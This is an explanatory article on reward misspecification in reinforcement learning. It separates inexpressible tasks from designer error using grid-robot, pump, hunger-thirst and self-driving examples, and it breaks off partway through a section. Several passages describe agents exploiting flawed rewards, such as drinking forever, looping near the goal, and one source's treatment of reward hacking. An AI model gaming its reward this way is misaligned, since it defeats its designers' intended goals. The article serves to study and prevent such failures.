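# Reward Misspecification from Inexpressible Tasks and from Designer Error

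## In what two ways can a reward function fail to say what its designer wants?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that computes it. Designers write this rule to convey a goal, such as reaching a destination or keeping a pole upright. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the rule and the goal. An agent that learns from a misspecified reward function can collect a lot of reward and still do badly at the designer's goal.

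A reward function can fail to express what its designer wants for two reasons. The designer may write an inadequate function even though an adequate one exists. Or there may be no adequate function of the form the designer has to use, so even a designer who makes no mistakes would fall short.

### A robot in a grid

A robot starts in the bottom-left cell of a room divided into a three-by-three grid, and its charger is in the top-right cell. The *state* is the information the model includes about the current situation, here only the robot's position (x, y). In each state the robot has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. The states and actions, together with fixed probabilities for where each action leads (the wheels may slip) and a reward at each step, form a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of the field. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

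A *Markov reward function* is memoryless, meaning it computes the reward from only the current state, the action and the next state.

Suppose the robot gets 1 for entering the charger's cell, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

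$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

If the wheels never slip, the shortest route takes four moves. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9³, about 0.73, while a six-move detour has a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.59. The discount gives shorter trips a higher return even though the reward function has no term for speed. The *value* of a policy is its average return from the start state, and training searches for a policy with the highest value.

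The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward, holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is almost trivially true if the reward may depend on the agent's whole history. When preferences obey the usual axioms of rational choice, the reward at each step can be the change in the utility of the agent's history so far. But such a reward requires a complete memory of that history. In the nine-cell room there are 36 pairs of a position and an action, but more than a million possible sequences of ten moves. Markov rewards are the standard partly because they don't have to distinguish so many histories, but they can express fewer goals.

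### What Alice wants and what Bob receives

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study the hypothesis through a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has a task in mind and turns it into a reward function, which Bob learns to maximize. This separates two easily confused questions, what the task is and which signal can convey it to Bob. Reward concerns the second. Alice may know every detail of the environment and use all of that knowledge to define her task, while Bob can learn only from his own interaction with the environment.

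Abel and colleagues let Alice define a task by picking a set of acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking trajectories (for example, reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else a subgoal in under twenty). A goal alone would not be detailed enough. If one of the cells contains a fire, "get to the charger quickly" identifies the best behavior but doesn't specify whether driving into the fire is worse than never leaving the start. Alice surely has a view on that, and a good account of her task should include it.

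In the strict sense, a reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies when all of them share the highest value and every other policy has a lower one. The individual numbers have meaning only through the ranking they produce. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to the syntax of a language, with preferences over behavior as its meaning. If Alice doubles every reward in the grid, each policy keeps its place in the ranking, so her two reward functions mean the same thing. She needs some assignment of numbers that yields the ranking she wants.

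Sometimes no reward function can express what the designer wants. Suppose Alice wants the robot to always move in the same direction, no matter which. Four policies are acceptable: always up, always down, always left, and always right. Abel and colleagues note that if the state includes only the robot's position, no Markov reward function can rank those four above all the others. Roughly, the robot gets the same reward for stepping up from the middle cell whether it came from below, and so kept its direction, or from the left, and so turned.

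Self-driving cars provide an example of the other kind. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared the returns that published reward functions give to two trips, one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one where it never leaves its parking space. Most of the functions they could check give the crash a higher return, which is presumably not what the designers wanted.

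For example, suppose a reward function gives 1 point per 100 meters of progress and subtracts 10 for a collision, with no discounting. On a four-kilometer route, a car that crashes halfway gets 20 − 10 = 10 points, which is more than the 0 points for a car that stays parked. The designer can fix this by raising the penalty to 100, which lowers the crash score to −80. This changes only one number and keeps the same measurements and formula.

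### The two gaps

To put both failures on one scale, suppose that a function U scores every policy by how well it serves what the designer wants. Let π\* be the policy with the highest score, counting policies that use memory. Now fix the permitted form of the reward, such as Markov functions of the position. Let R₁ be the reward function of that form whose optimal policy, π₁, scores highest on U. Let R₂ be the reward function that the designer actually wrote, also of that form, and π₂ its optimal policy. Then

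$$U(\pi^*) - U(\pi_2) = \underbrace{U(\pi^*) - U(\pi_1)}_{\text{expressivity gap}} + \underbrace{U(\pi_1) - U(\pi_2)}_{\text{design gap}}$$

The *expressivity gap* is the loss that remains under the best reward of the permitted form. The *design gap* is the additional loss when the designer writes a worse reward of that form. Neither gap can be negative. This decomposition is original to this text and connects research on what rewards can express with research on how people write them. No paper seems to draw the contrast under these names.

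As it stands, the same-direction robot example has an expressivity gap of zero. Alice is content with any direction, so she can reward upward moves and the robot will satisfy her by going up, even though no reward function expresses her full set of four policies. An inexpressible task therefore doesn't always produce a gap, but it does when the right action depends on a fact that the state leaves out.

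Suppose that at the start of each run someone pushes the robot into the middle cell, from the left in 70% of runs and from below in 30%, and that Alice wants it to keep moving in the direction of the push. Let U be the share of runs in which it does. A policy that remembers the push scores 1. But a Markov reward over positions assigns the same number to a step up from the middle cell after either push, so remembering the push doesn't help an agent maximize it. Alice does best by rewarding moves to the right, which scores 0.7 and leaves an expressivity gap of 0.3. Now suppose she misremembers which push is more common and rewards upward moves instead. The robot always goes up, U falls to 0.3, and the design gap is 0.4.

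The gaps measure loss in behavior, so a small error in writing the reward function can leave a large design gap. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), an agent optimizes a reward function in which the means to a goal are slightly confused with the goal itself, and it performs poorly by the true reward.

Judging rewards by a separate score is an older idea. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) define the optimal reward function as the one, within a given space, that leads an agent to the highest expected fitness, where fitness is a separate function of the agent's history. This is close to R₁, with fitness in place of U. In one experiment, a simulated animal gains fitness only while it is not hungry, but it cannot eat when thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward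 based on fitness alone penalized thirst, which has no direct effect on fitness.

Their score, however, covers everything the agent does while it is still learning, so a good reward under that score also has to help the agent learn. The two gaps rest on the assumption that training finds the best policy for whatever reward it gets. Where it doesn't, the shortfall is a third loss.

### The parallel in statistics

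Statisticians make a similar distinction. A straight line fitted to a sample of points can be wrong because the true relation is curved, or because the sample is a poor guide to which line is best. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) defines *approximation error* as the excess error of the best predictor in the chosen family over the best predictor of any kind, and *estimation error* as the further excess error of the predictor that the sample yields. More data reduces only the estimation error. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) applies this distinction to decisions and measures the loss in policy value. This is the closest formal analogue of the two gaps, but it limits the family of policies, whereas the expressivity gap comes from a limit on the family of rewards.

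When the family grows, approximation error falls, but estimation error may rise because the best member becomes harder to find, as *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) explains. Likewise, if Alice can write a reward that depends on the last ten moves, her expressivity gap shrinks or stays the same, but she has many more chances to make a mistake.

The analogy breaks down because the second error has a different source in each case. Estimation error comes from a finite sample and is usually reduced by collecting a larger one. A design gap, such as the collision penalty set at 10, comes from a designer's oversight or shortcut rather than a lack of data.

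### What the split takes for granted

The decomposition needs a numerical U, and Alice's tasks are sets and rankings, which have no sizes. She could score acceptable policies 1 and all others 0, but that treats a near miss and a catastrophe alike. In practice U is rarely available at all. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure the degree to which a reward function conforms to the interests of the people it affects, and found none. The gaps are therefore mostly an aid to thinking. (If Alice did have U, she still couldn't just hand it to Bob as his reward, since U scores whole policies and a Markov reward must attach a number to each single step.)

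The split between design gap and expressivity gap also depends on what form the reward function is allowed to take. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a true reward function that represents the designer's preferences. Because those preferences are too complex to specify exactly, the agent optimizes a stand-in, called a *proxy reward*. If the designer may write a reward of any length, an adequate one exists by assumption, and the whole loss is a design gap. If the reward is limited to ten weighted terms, any loss that remains under the best ten-term reward is an expressivity gap. Both readings are valid, so people who argue about whether a failure was avoidable should first check that they have the same form in mind.

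The closest precedent for this contrast comes from economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract, which can never cover every contingency. The paper sets aside plain errors, where designers misstate what they want, as less interesting. It argues that most misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable because designers cannot think of everything, a fuller reward would take too much effort, or known techniques cannot implement it. This distinction differs from the one between the design gap and the expressivity gap. A designer who fails to foresee some circumstance leaves a design gap if a better reward of the same form existed, even if the oversight is forgivable. What the paper calls unavoidable depends partly on the designer's limits, whereas the expressivity gap would remain even if the designer had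 perfect foresight.

### Why it matters which gap is open

Fixing one gap can leave the other untouched. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar point about reward hacking, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The designer generally has to revise a flawed reward, but if the reward is reasonable and the learning environment has bugs or missing constraints, the designer usually has to fix the environment instead.

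The two gaps let us quantify the wasted effort. No matter how long Alice adjusts her position-only reward, she can't get the pushed robot's U above 0.7. Recording the direction of the push in the state would raise that ceiling to 1. But if she does that and keeps her old reward for upward moves, the robot still goes up every time and U stays at 0.3. Her expressivity gap drops from 0.3 to zero, while her design gap grows from 0.4 to 0.7.

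## When can no reward over the given state express the task?

The pushed robot loses 0.3 of its score to inexpressibility, while the robot that must keep to one direction loses none. Telling such cases apart requires an exact definition of "express" and an example small enough to check by hand.

### What a reward has to get right

Abel and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and actions. Their policies are *deterministic* and *memoryless*, meaning that the current state alone determines the action. They compare policies by their value from the start state.

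In the strict sense, a reward function that expresses a set of acceptable policies (or "realizes" it, in Abel and colleagues' term) makes them all tie for the highest value. A looser sense allows acceptable policies to differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

An ordering of policies can express more detail than a set of acceptable policies. Alice can rank one policy above another, declare a tie, or leave a pair uncompared. A reward function realizes the ordering if the policies' values under it match every comparison she makes, including ties. A strict set of acceptable policies is an ordering with two levels.

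A trajectory ordering compares sequences of states and actions that have the same length and begin at the start state. To express the ordering, a reward function must give these sequences discounted returns that match Alice's comparisons.

### A pump that should run once a day

Abel and colleagues prove their main result with an environment of two states and two actions, where the task is to take each action in exactly one state.

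Suppose a pump fills a water tank. The state alternates between day and night whatever the pump does, and in each state the pump can be on or off. Alice wants it to run in exactly one of the two and doesn't mind which. If it runs in both, the tank overflows, and if it runs in neither, the tank goes dry. There are four policies: day only, night only, both and neither. The first two are acceptable.

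The value of a policy depends on how often each state comes up, with later visits discounted. Call the discounted number of days D and the discounted number of nights N. If the run starts by day and γ is 0.9, then

$$D = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots \approx 5.26, \qquad N = \gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots \approx 4.74$$

The pump can't change these numbers, because the clock runs regardless. Write r(day, on) for the reward for running by day, and so on. The four values are

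$$\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{day only}} &= D\,r(\text{day, on}) + N\,r(\text{night, off})\\
V_{\text{night only}} &= D\,r(\text{day, off}) + N\,r(\text{night, on})\\
V_{\text{both}} &= D\,r(\text{day, on}) + N\,r(\text{night, on})\\
V_{\text{neither}} &= D\,r(\text{day, off}) + N\,r(\text{night, off})
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

$$V_{\text{day only}} + V_{\text{night only}} = V_{\text{both}} + V_{\text{neither}}$$

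If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are always equal, so no reward function can rank the acceptable policies on top, even in the looser sense. If Alice gives day only and night only the same highest value, v, the other two values must add up to 2v. Neither can exceed v, so both equal v, and all four policies are optimal.

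Letting the reward also depend on the next state doesn't help, because the current state already determines the next one. Comparing trajectories instead of policies doesn't help either. Over one day and one night, the return is the day's reward plus γ times the night's, and the same four terms cancel.

If each policy is plotted as a point, with its discounted running time by day on one axis and by night on the other, the four policies form the corners of a rectangle. The two acceptable policies are at opposite corners, and so are the two unacceptable ones. To rank the acceptable pair above the unacceptable pair, a reward function must separate them with a straight line, which is impossible because the diagonals joining each pair cross. Miura (2023) proves the general rule in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted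 counts of every state-action pair, a reward function can rank all the acceptable policies above all the unacceptable ones exactly when the smallest convex shapes around the two groups don't meet.

The strict sense has a simpler rule. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if each state can be given a list of allowed actions such that the set consists of all the policies that keep to the lists. The pump has three possible lists per state (on, off, or either), so nine sets are expressible. Its four policies form fifteen non-empty sets, so six are inexpressible in the strict sense. Four of these six leave out a single policy, and they are expressible in the looser sense. For example, a reward for running the pump ranks the policy "neither" below the other three. Only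 the two diagonals are inexpressible in both senses.

The same rule shows that no reward over the given state can express the task of keeping to one direction, whichever direction that is. If "always up" and "always right" are both optimal, then going up in some cells and right in others is also optimal, even though the robot changes direction.

### How far the result reaches

Abel and colleagues' general theorem is that, for each of the three task types, some environment has a task that no Markov reward function realizes. The two-state task serves as the example for all three. Abel and Ho restate the theorem informally as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of policies, which is too strong. An environment with one state and two actions is a counterexample, because it has only three non-empty sets of policies and a reward function can express each of them.

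Some of the failures are harmless. Abel and colleagues give another example in which the agent can stay in its start state forever. Alice accepts only a policy that stays there and would take a particular action in a second state, which it never visits. No reward can rank this policy above one that differs only in the unvisited state. The two policies produce exactly the same histories, so Alice won't see a difference between them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the outset for this reason.

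Redesigning the pump's environment may not help Alice. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks remain inexpressible even when the designer can choose the transitions as well as the reward, and that the same is true when the designer can choose the discount factor as well as the reward. The two-state task is again the example. A new discount factor changes D and N but leaves the two sums equal.

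Changing the transitions requires a different argument, because the actions could then affect how much time the agent spends in each state. Suppose some reward ranked day only and night only above the other two policies. If one of them isn't optimal, then by the policy improvement theorem Alice can change its action in a single state and get a policy at least as good. But any single change turns an acceptable policy into both or neither, which the reward was supposed to rank lower. If day only and night only are both optimal, combining their actions gives an unacceptable policy that is also optimal, which again contradicts the ranking.

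This argument also applies to more than two states. If a reward function realizes a set of acceptable policies, one can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. Alice's tasks for the pump and for the one-direction robot both violate this condition, because each allows very different policies but forbids everything in between.

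Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. In their example, an agent starts in one of two rooms at random, and the task is to press button A in room 1 and button B in room 2. In the first environment, A keeps the agent where it is and B sends it to the other room, so an agent that does the task ends up staying in room 1. In the second environment, the buttons have the opposite effects, so the agent ends up staying in room 2. If the reward depends only on the room, room 1 must have the higher reward in the first environment and room 2 in the second. Whichever reward Alice chooses, an agent that maximizes it can press the wrong buttons in one of the two environments.

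That example depends on the restriction to rooms. A reward for pressing the right button would work in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist when the reward may depend on actions, and for orderings of policies it is easy to construct one. Suppose Alice now ranks both first and neither last, with day only and night only tied in between. Let x be the extra reward for running rather than not running by day, and y the same for night. The tie requires x = γy. With γ = 0.9 she can meet this condition, and with γ = 0.5 she can meet it too, but a single reward function can do so in both cases only if x and y are zero, which makes all four policies tie. (Abel and colleagues count the discount factor as part of the environment.)

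### How common are inexpressible tasks?

To find out whether these cases are rare, Abel and colleagues generated tasks at random. For each setting, they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies and used a linear program to check whether any reward function realizes each set. Most of the environments had four states and three actions, which makes 81 deterministic policies. The discount factor was 0.95, the transitions were random but fixed, and each set contained two policies, except when they varied these features.

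The experiments varied six features, one at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differ. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. Clearly more sets could be expressed under the looser sense of "realize" than under the strict one. Larger sets were harder to express, but the most striking trend was that expressibility fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike.

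The rule about lists of allowed actions explains that drop, at least for the strict sense. Two policies that disagree in just one state can be the only optimal ones. But if they disagree in all four states, and the agent visits all four, then any reward that makes both of them optimal also makes the 14 other policies that combine their actions optimal.

These are toy environments, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold in general. Random sets of policies also differ from most real tasks, because the policies a designer would accept usually share a purpose and randomly drawn ones don't. So the fractions don't estimate how many real tasks are inexpressible. The experiment does show that counterexamples don't have to be carefully constructed, since many randomly drawn sets are inexpressible.

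### Five conditions on what Alice wants

Bowling and colleagues look for the property that separates expressible goals from inexpressible ones. They start from preferences over histories, and over lotteries that yield one history or another with given probabilities. A Markov reward function can represent such preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. (The theorem lets the discount factor vary from step to step.)

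Four of the axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Completeness* means that for any two options, Alice either prefers one or is indifferent, so she can't call them impossible to compare. *Transitivity* means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C, which rules out cycles. *Independence* means that mixing each of two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which she prefers. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate. *Continuity* means that if she ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. If she likes apples best, bananas second and chocolate least, then at some odds she is indifferent between a certain banana and a gamble for an apple or chocolate.

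The fifth axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*, is about time. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. If u measures how much Alice likes a history, the axiom requires

$$u(t \text{ then } A) - u(t \text{ then } B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. In plain words, a shared past can shrink the difference between two futures, or erase it, but can't reverse it.

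Many reasonable people break this axiom when they choose meals. Someone who dislikes eating the same dish twice in a day prefers rice for dinner after a lunch of pasta, and pasta after a lunch of rice. Let A be a dinner of rice and B a dinner of pasta. Under the axiom, the preference after a pasta lunch implies that A is better than B in itself, and the preference after a rice lunch implies the opposite. This diner is not irrational and can satisfy the other four axioms. But no Markov reward function can represent these preferences if the state records only which meal of the day it is. Alice's pump is the same case with water instead of food, and Bowling and colleagues trace the failure of the two-state task to this axiom.

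The earlier *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defines a weaker axiom, *memorylessness*, which requires only that the past not change how Alice ranks possible futures. If her preferences satisfy it and the four classical axioms, they can be described by giving each step a reward and a multiplier that scales everything that comes later. Describing them by a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, *additivity*. The diner already violates memorylessness, so multipliers wouldn't help. Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may exceed 1, and to additivity if γ(t) is always exactly 1.

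*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who writes down a Markov reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and ought to ask whether that is appropriate. Completeness, like the fifth axiom, is open to doubt. The economist Robert Aumann criticized it in 1962 because it demands so much of the person who holds the preferences. A designer may have no view on how to trade one virtue against another, such as justice against mercy. The orderings of Abel and colleagues let Alice leave such pairs open, but a reward function gives every policy a value, so every pair of policies gets ranked or tied, including those she never compared.

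### Isn't one good policy enough?

One could object that Alice doesn't need a reward that expresses her whole set of acceptable policies, because the pump will only ever follow one of them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to construct a reward for any single deterministic, memoryless policy. The reward is +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes, and −1 otherwise. The chosen policy receives +1 at every step, and no policy can do better.

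If Alice applies the recipe to day only, with γ = 0.9, the four policies have these values:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | Yes | 10 |
| Both | No | 0.53 |
| Neither | No | −0.53 |
| Night only | Yes | −10 |

A pump that learns the optimal policy runs by day, stops at night, and keeps the tank at the right level. The task is inexpressible, but its expressivity gap is zero.

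Skalse and Abate accept that if a task is just a desired policy of this kind, the question of what rewards can express becomes rather trivial. But they reply that real agents seldom find the optimal policy. In robotics, for instance, finding the globally optimal policy is usually infeasible. Training stops at an imperfect policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. They therefore define a task as an ordering of all policies.

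In the table, running the pump only at night is acceptable but has the lowest value of any policy. Suppose training starts from this policy and ends after changing the pump's action in one state. If the pump also starts running by day, the value rises from −10 to 0.53 and the tank overflows. If it stops running at night instead, the value rises to −0.53 and the tank goes dry. Either way, training on this reward has replaced an acceptable policy with an unacceptable one, and the training curve would show improvement.

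No choice of rewards can prevent this. To make the day-only policy the single best, Alice must reward running more than stopping during the day, and stopping more than running at night. The night-only policy does the opposite in both periods, so it is always the single worst.

The strength of the reply depends on the training. With only four pump policies, training will find the best one almost immediately, and the ranking of the rest then doesn't matter. Even in a large environment, Alice only needs the right order among the policies that training might produce. She rarely knows in advance which those are, so Skalse and Abate regard the correct ordering of all policies as the only robust safeguard. They identify a real risk but leave open how much an agent can lose when a designer approximates an inexpressible task with a Markov reward.

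The objection has another weakness, which may matter more in practice. The +1/−1 recipe requires Alice to already know the right action in every state, in which case she could program the pump directly and skip the learning. Bowling and colleagues similarly complain that treating goals as policies leaves the agent with nothing to work out except how to carry out instructions. The recipe also ties the reward to one environment. If a technician wires the grid robot's motors backwards, a reward for the action "up" will drive it down, but a reward for reaching the charger will still send it there.

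### When the agent has to behave badly

Every finite MDP with a Markov reward function has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, and the +1/−1 recipe can make any such policy optimal. This gives a simple formula for the expressivity gap, provided that the reward may depend on the action and training reaches the optimum. The gap is the difference in U between the best policy of any kind and the best deterministic, memoryless policy. (If several policies tie for the highest value, a better one may be among them, but the reward gives the agent no reason to pick it.)

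This difference is zero for the pump and 0.3 for the pushed robot, because a memoryless policy can't remember the push. So inexpressibility forces bad behavior when every fully acceptable policy needs something that a deterministic, memoryless policy lacks. Often that is memory, either of an event such as the push or, for some attitudes to risk, of what the agent has already won or lost.

A task can also be inexpressible because it requires the agent to act randomly. Skalse and Abate mention rock, paper, scissors, in which a good player chooses each move with equal probability. Let U be the share of rounds won against an opponent who knows the agent's policy. An agent that always plays the same move wins nothing, while one that mixes the three equally wins a third of its rounds. But under a Markov reward, the value of the mix is the average of the values of the three single-move policies.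 An average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one of those policies gets at least as much reward as the mix. The expressivity gap is one third. The current state already contains everything about the game, so the gap doesn't come from missing information.

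## What do designers get wrong when an adequate reward exists?

Even when a task has an expressivity gap of zero, its designer can write a bad reward. The cleanest way to study this failure is to give designers a task whose correct Markov reward the researchers already know. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) did this with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning.

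### A grid with a known answer

Their task, Hungry Thirsty, is a version of the one Singh and colleagues used for their simulated animal. An agent moves around a small grid with some walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, with the corners chosen at random for each agent. On each of 200 steps, the agent can move in one of four directions, eat, or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to be hungry on as few steps as possible.

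Participants wrote a reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A correct reward is [0, 0, 1, 1] for the states "hungry and thirsty", "only hungry", "only thirsty" and "neither", in that order. It gives 1 for every step without hunger, so the undiscounted return equals the score and the expressivity gap is zero.

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdocs, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward and a learning algorithm with its settings, train at least three agents, and submit the best combination. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four one.

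Booth and colleagues then computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward, so that no reward would fail because of bad luck in training. 83% of the rewards led to the right behavior when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Participants had been instructed to write a reward that works in every layout, so 53% of them failed to encode the task.

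### Why drinking forever can win

Participant P25 reasoned aloud that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and deserves the maximum reward, that being only hungry is better than being only thirsty, and that being both is worst. P25 gave these states rewards of 1.0, 0.3, −0.35 and −1.0, respectively. The ranking of states looks sensible, but the optimal policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely.

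Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the small grid, and ignore discounting. Once the agent starts eating, thirst returns after ten steps on average, so it typically eats for nine steps without thirst and becomes thirsty on the tenth. A complete trip from the water to the food and back then looks like this:

| Stage | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
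|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Eat, and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

An agent that spends those 29 steps drinking is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. In practice, the trip earns less than the table shows, because 61% of the time the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back. Under the correct reward, the complete trip would earn 10 and drinking would earn nothing. An agent that fetches food in this layout can expect roughly 45 steps without hunger out of 200, while P25's agent gets none.

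P25's reward mistakenly rewards the agent on every step at the water and penalizes it on every step of the walk back. Another participant, P23, spotted both problems and warned that an agent would collect the positive reward at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which has milder versions of the same two problems. With the food three steps away, a complete trip earns 11.35 under this reward and drinking for the same time earns 8.5. With the food nine steps away, the trip earns 14.05 and drinking earns 14.5. This agrees with Booth and colleagues' finding that P23's reward works when the food and water are in adjacent corners and fails when they are in opposite ones.

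Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state is. But an agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, so it also matters how long the agent can remain in a state and what it has to go through to reach a better one. Only 30% of participants mentioned such factors.

The same mistake can happen in the nine-cell room from the beginning. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* discusses a reward of 1 for every step toward the goal and 0 for any other step. Each reward is a fair rating of its step. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight to the charger earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.44. A robot that steps toward the charger, steps back, and repeats this forever earns about 5.26. A reward of −1 for every step before the goal avoids the problem, since the undiscounted return is then the negative of the travel time.

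### Guiding the agent and stating the task

All but one of the participants (97%) used reward shaping, adding reward to guide learning rather than to measure success. This was unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from the correct reward. Shaping is useful in many real tasks, where success is so rare that an agent with no other reward hardly learns anything. But an agent adds shaping rewards to its return like any others, so P25's reward of 0.3 for not being thirsty made avoiding thirst valuable in itself, when it was only a means of getting food.

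Designers who shape a reward may also tune it until one particular algorithm does well with it. Booth and colleagues studied the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easier layouts. They retrained agents on all of these rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 participants, a discarded reward clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. Participant P20, for example, abandoned a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs of the DDQN algorithm, and submitted one that gave 1,031.

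Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. Their test makes overfitting easy to find, since a participant with four rewards and three algorithms had many chances to fail. But a larger experiment without participants supports their conclusion. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did during training, then ranked them again after changing only the learning rate, which controls how much each new experience alters the agent's estimates. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

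An overfitted reward may still have the right optimal policy. In that case, it causes the third kind of loss rather than a design gap, because the loss arises when training doesn't find the best policy.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues examined the rewards that professional researchers had published in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and studied ten of them in detail. They developed eight sanity checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first five has a problem, while failing any of the last three is a warning sign.

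| Check | What failure looks like | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints on how to behave, and nobody has shown that they are harmless | 13 of 19 shape the reward |
| 2. Preference mismatch | People agree that one trip is better, but the reward ranks it lower | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | None of 9 demands safer driving than a drunk 16- to 17-year-old's |
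| 4. Learnable loophole | Trained agents have a bad habit that the reward encourages | No blatant cases, but one car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of a better line |
| 5. Missing attribute | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | All 10 leave out at least one |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent did well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
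| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms include a penalty for changing lanes, which usually encourages steady driving but also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Of the papers studied closely, eight used reward shaping, and none of them separated the shaping from the true reward.

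The third check is to calculate how many successful trips per crash would make driving exactly as good as staying parked, according to the reward. Knox's lecture gives the values for a 2018 reward for crossing intersections with a blocked view, one of the two rewards that passed the second check: 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision, and −0.01 per step. If we ignore the small penalty per step, a car that gets across safely ten times for every crash averages zero, the same as a car that never moves. At any better ratio, driving scores higher than staying parked.

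The strictest of the nine rewards would still approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk teenagers. The estimate is rough, because they multiplied the crash rate of 16- to 17-year-olds by 37 to allow for alcohol, but with a margin that wide its precision hardly matters. (One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

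Knox and colleagues argue that a collision penalty suited to a beginner becomes too small as the agent improves, even though the task stays the same. A designer could defend a small penalty on the grounds that beginners crash a lot, so a large one may teach an agent that never moving is safest, and it would never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or fixing the true penalty in advance and gradually raising the training penalty to match it.

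The second check also needs care, because a reward that ranks a crash above staying parked may still rank a safe, complete trip above both. Its optimal policy could then be fine and the design gap small. The bad ranking causes harm when training stops at an imperfect policy, the situation that worried Skalse and Abate.

### Wrong weights, wrong measures, wrong places

The driving papers had no correct reward for comparison, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had one for each task in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic, a COVID response, an Atari game and insulin dosing), trained agents on them, and scored the agents by the true reward. They sorted the flaws into three types.

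In a *misweighting*, the reward includes the right terms but gives them the wrong relative weights. In one traffic simulation, the flawed reward penalized lane changes too lightly, and the true reward dropped sharply once the agent's neural network passed a certain size.

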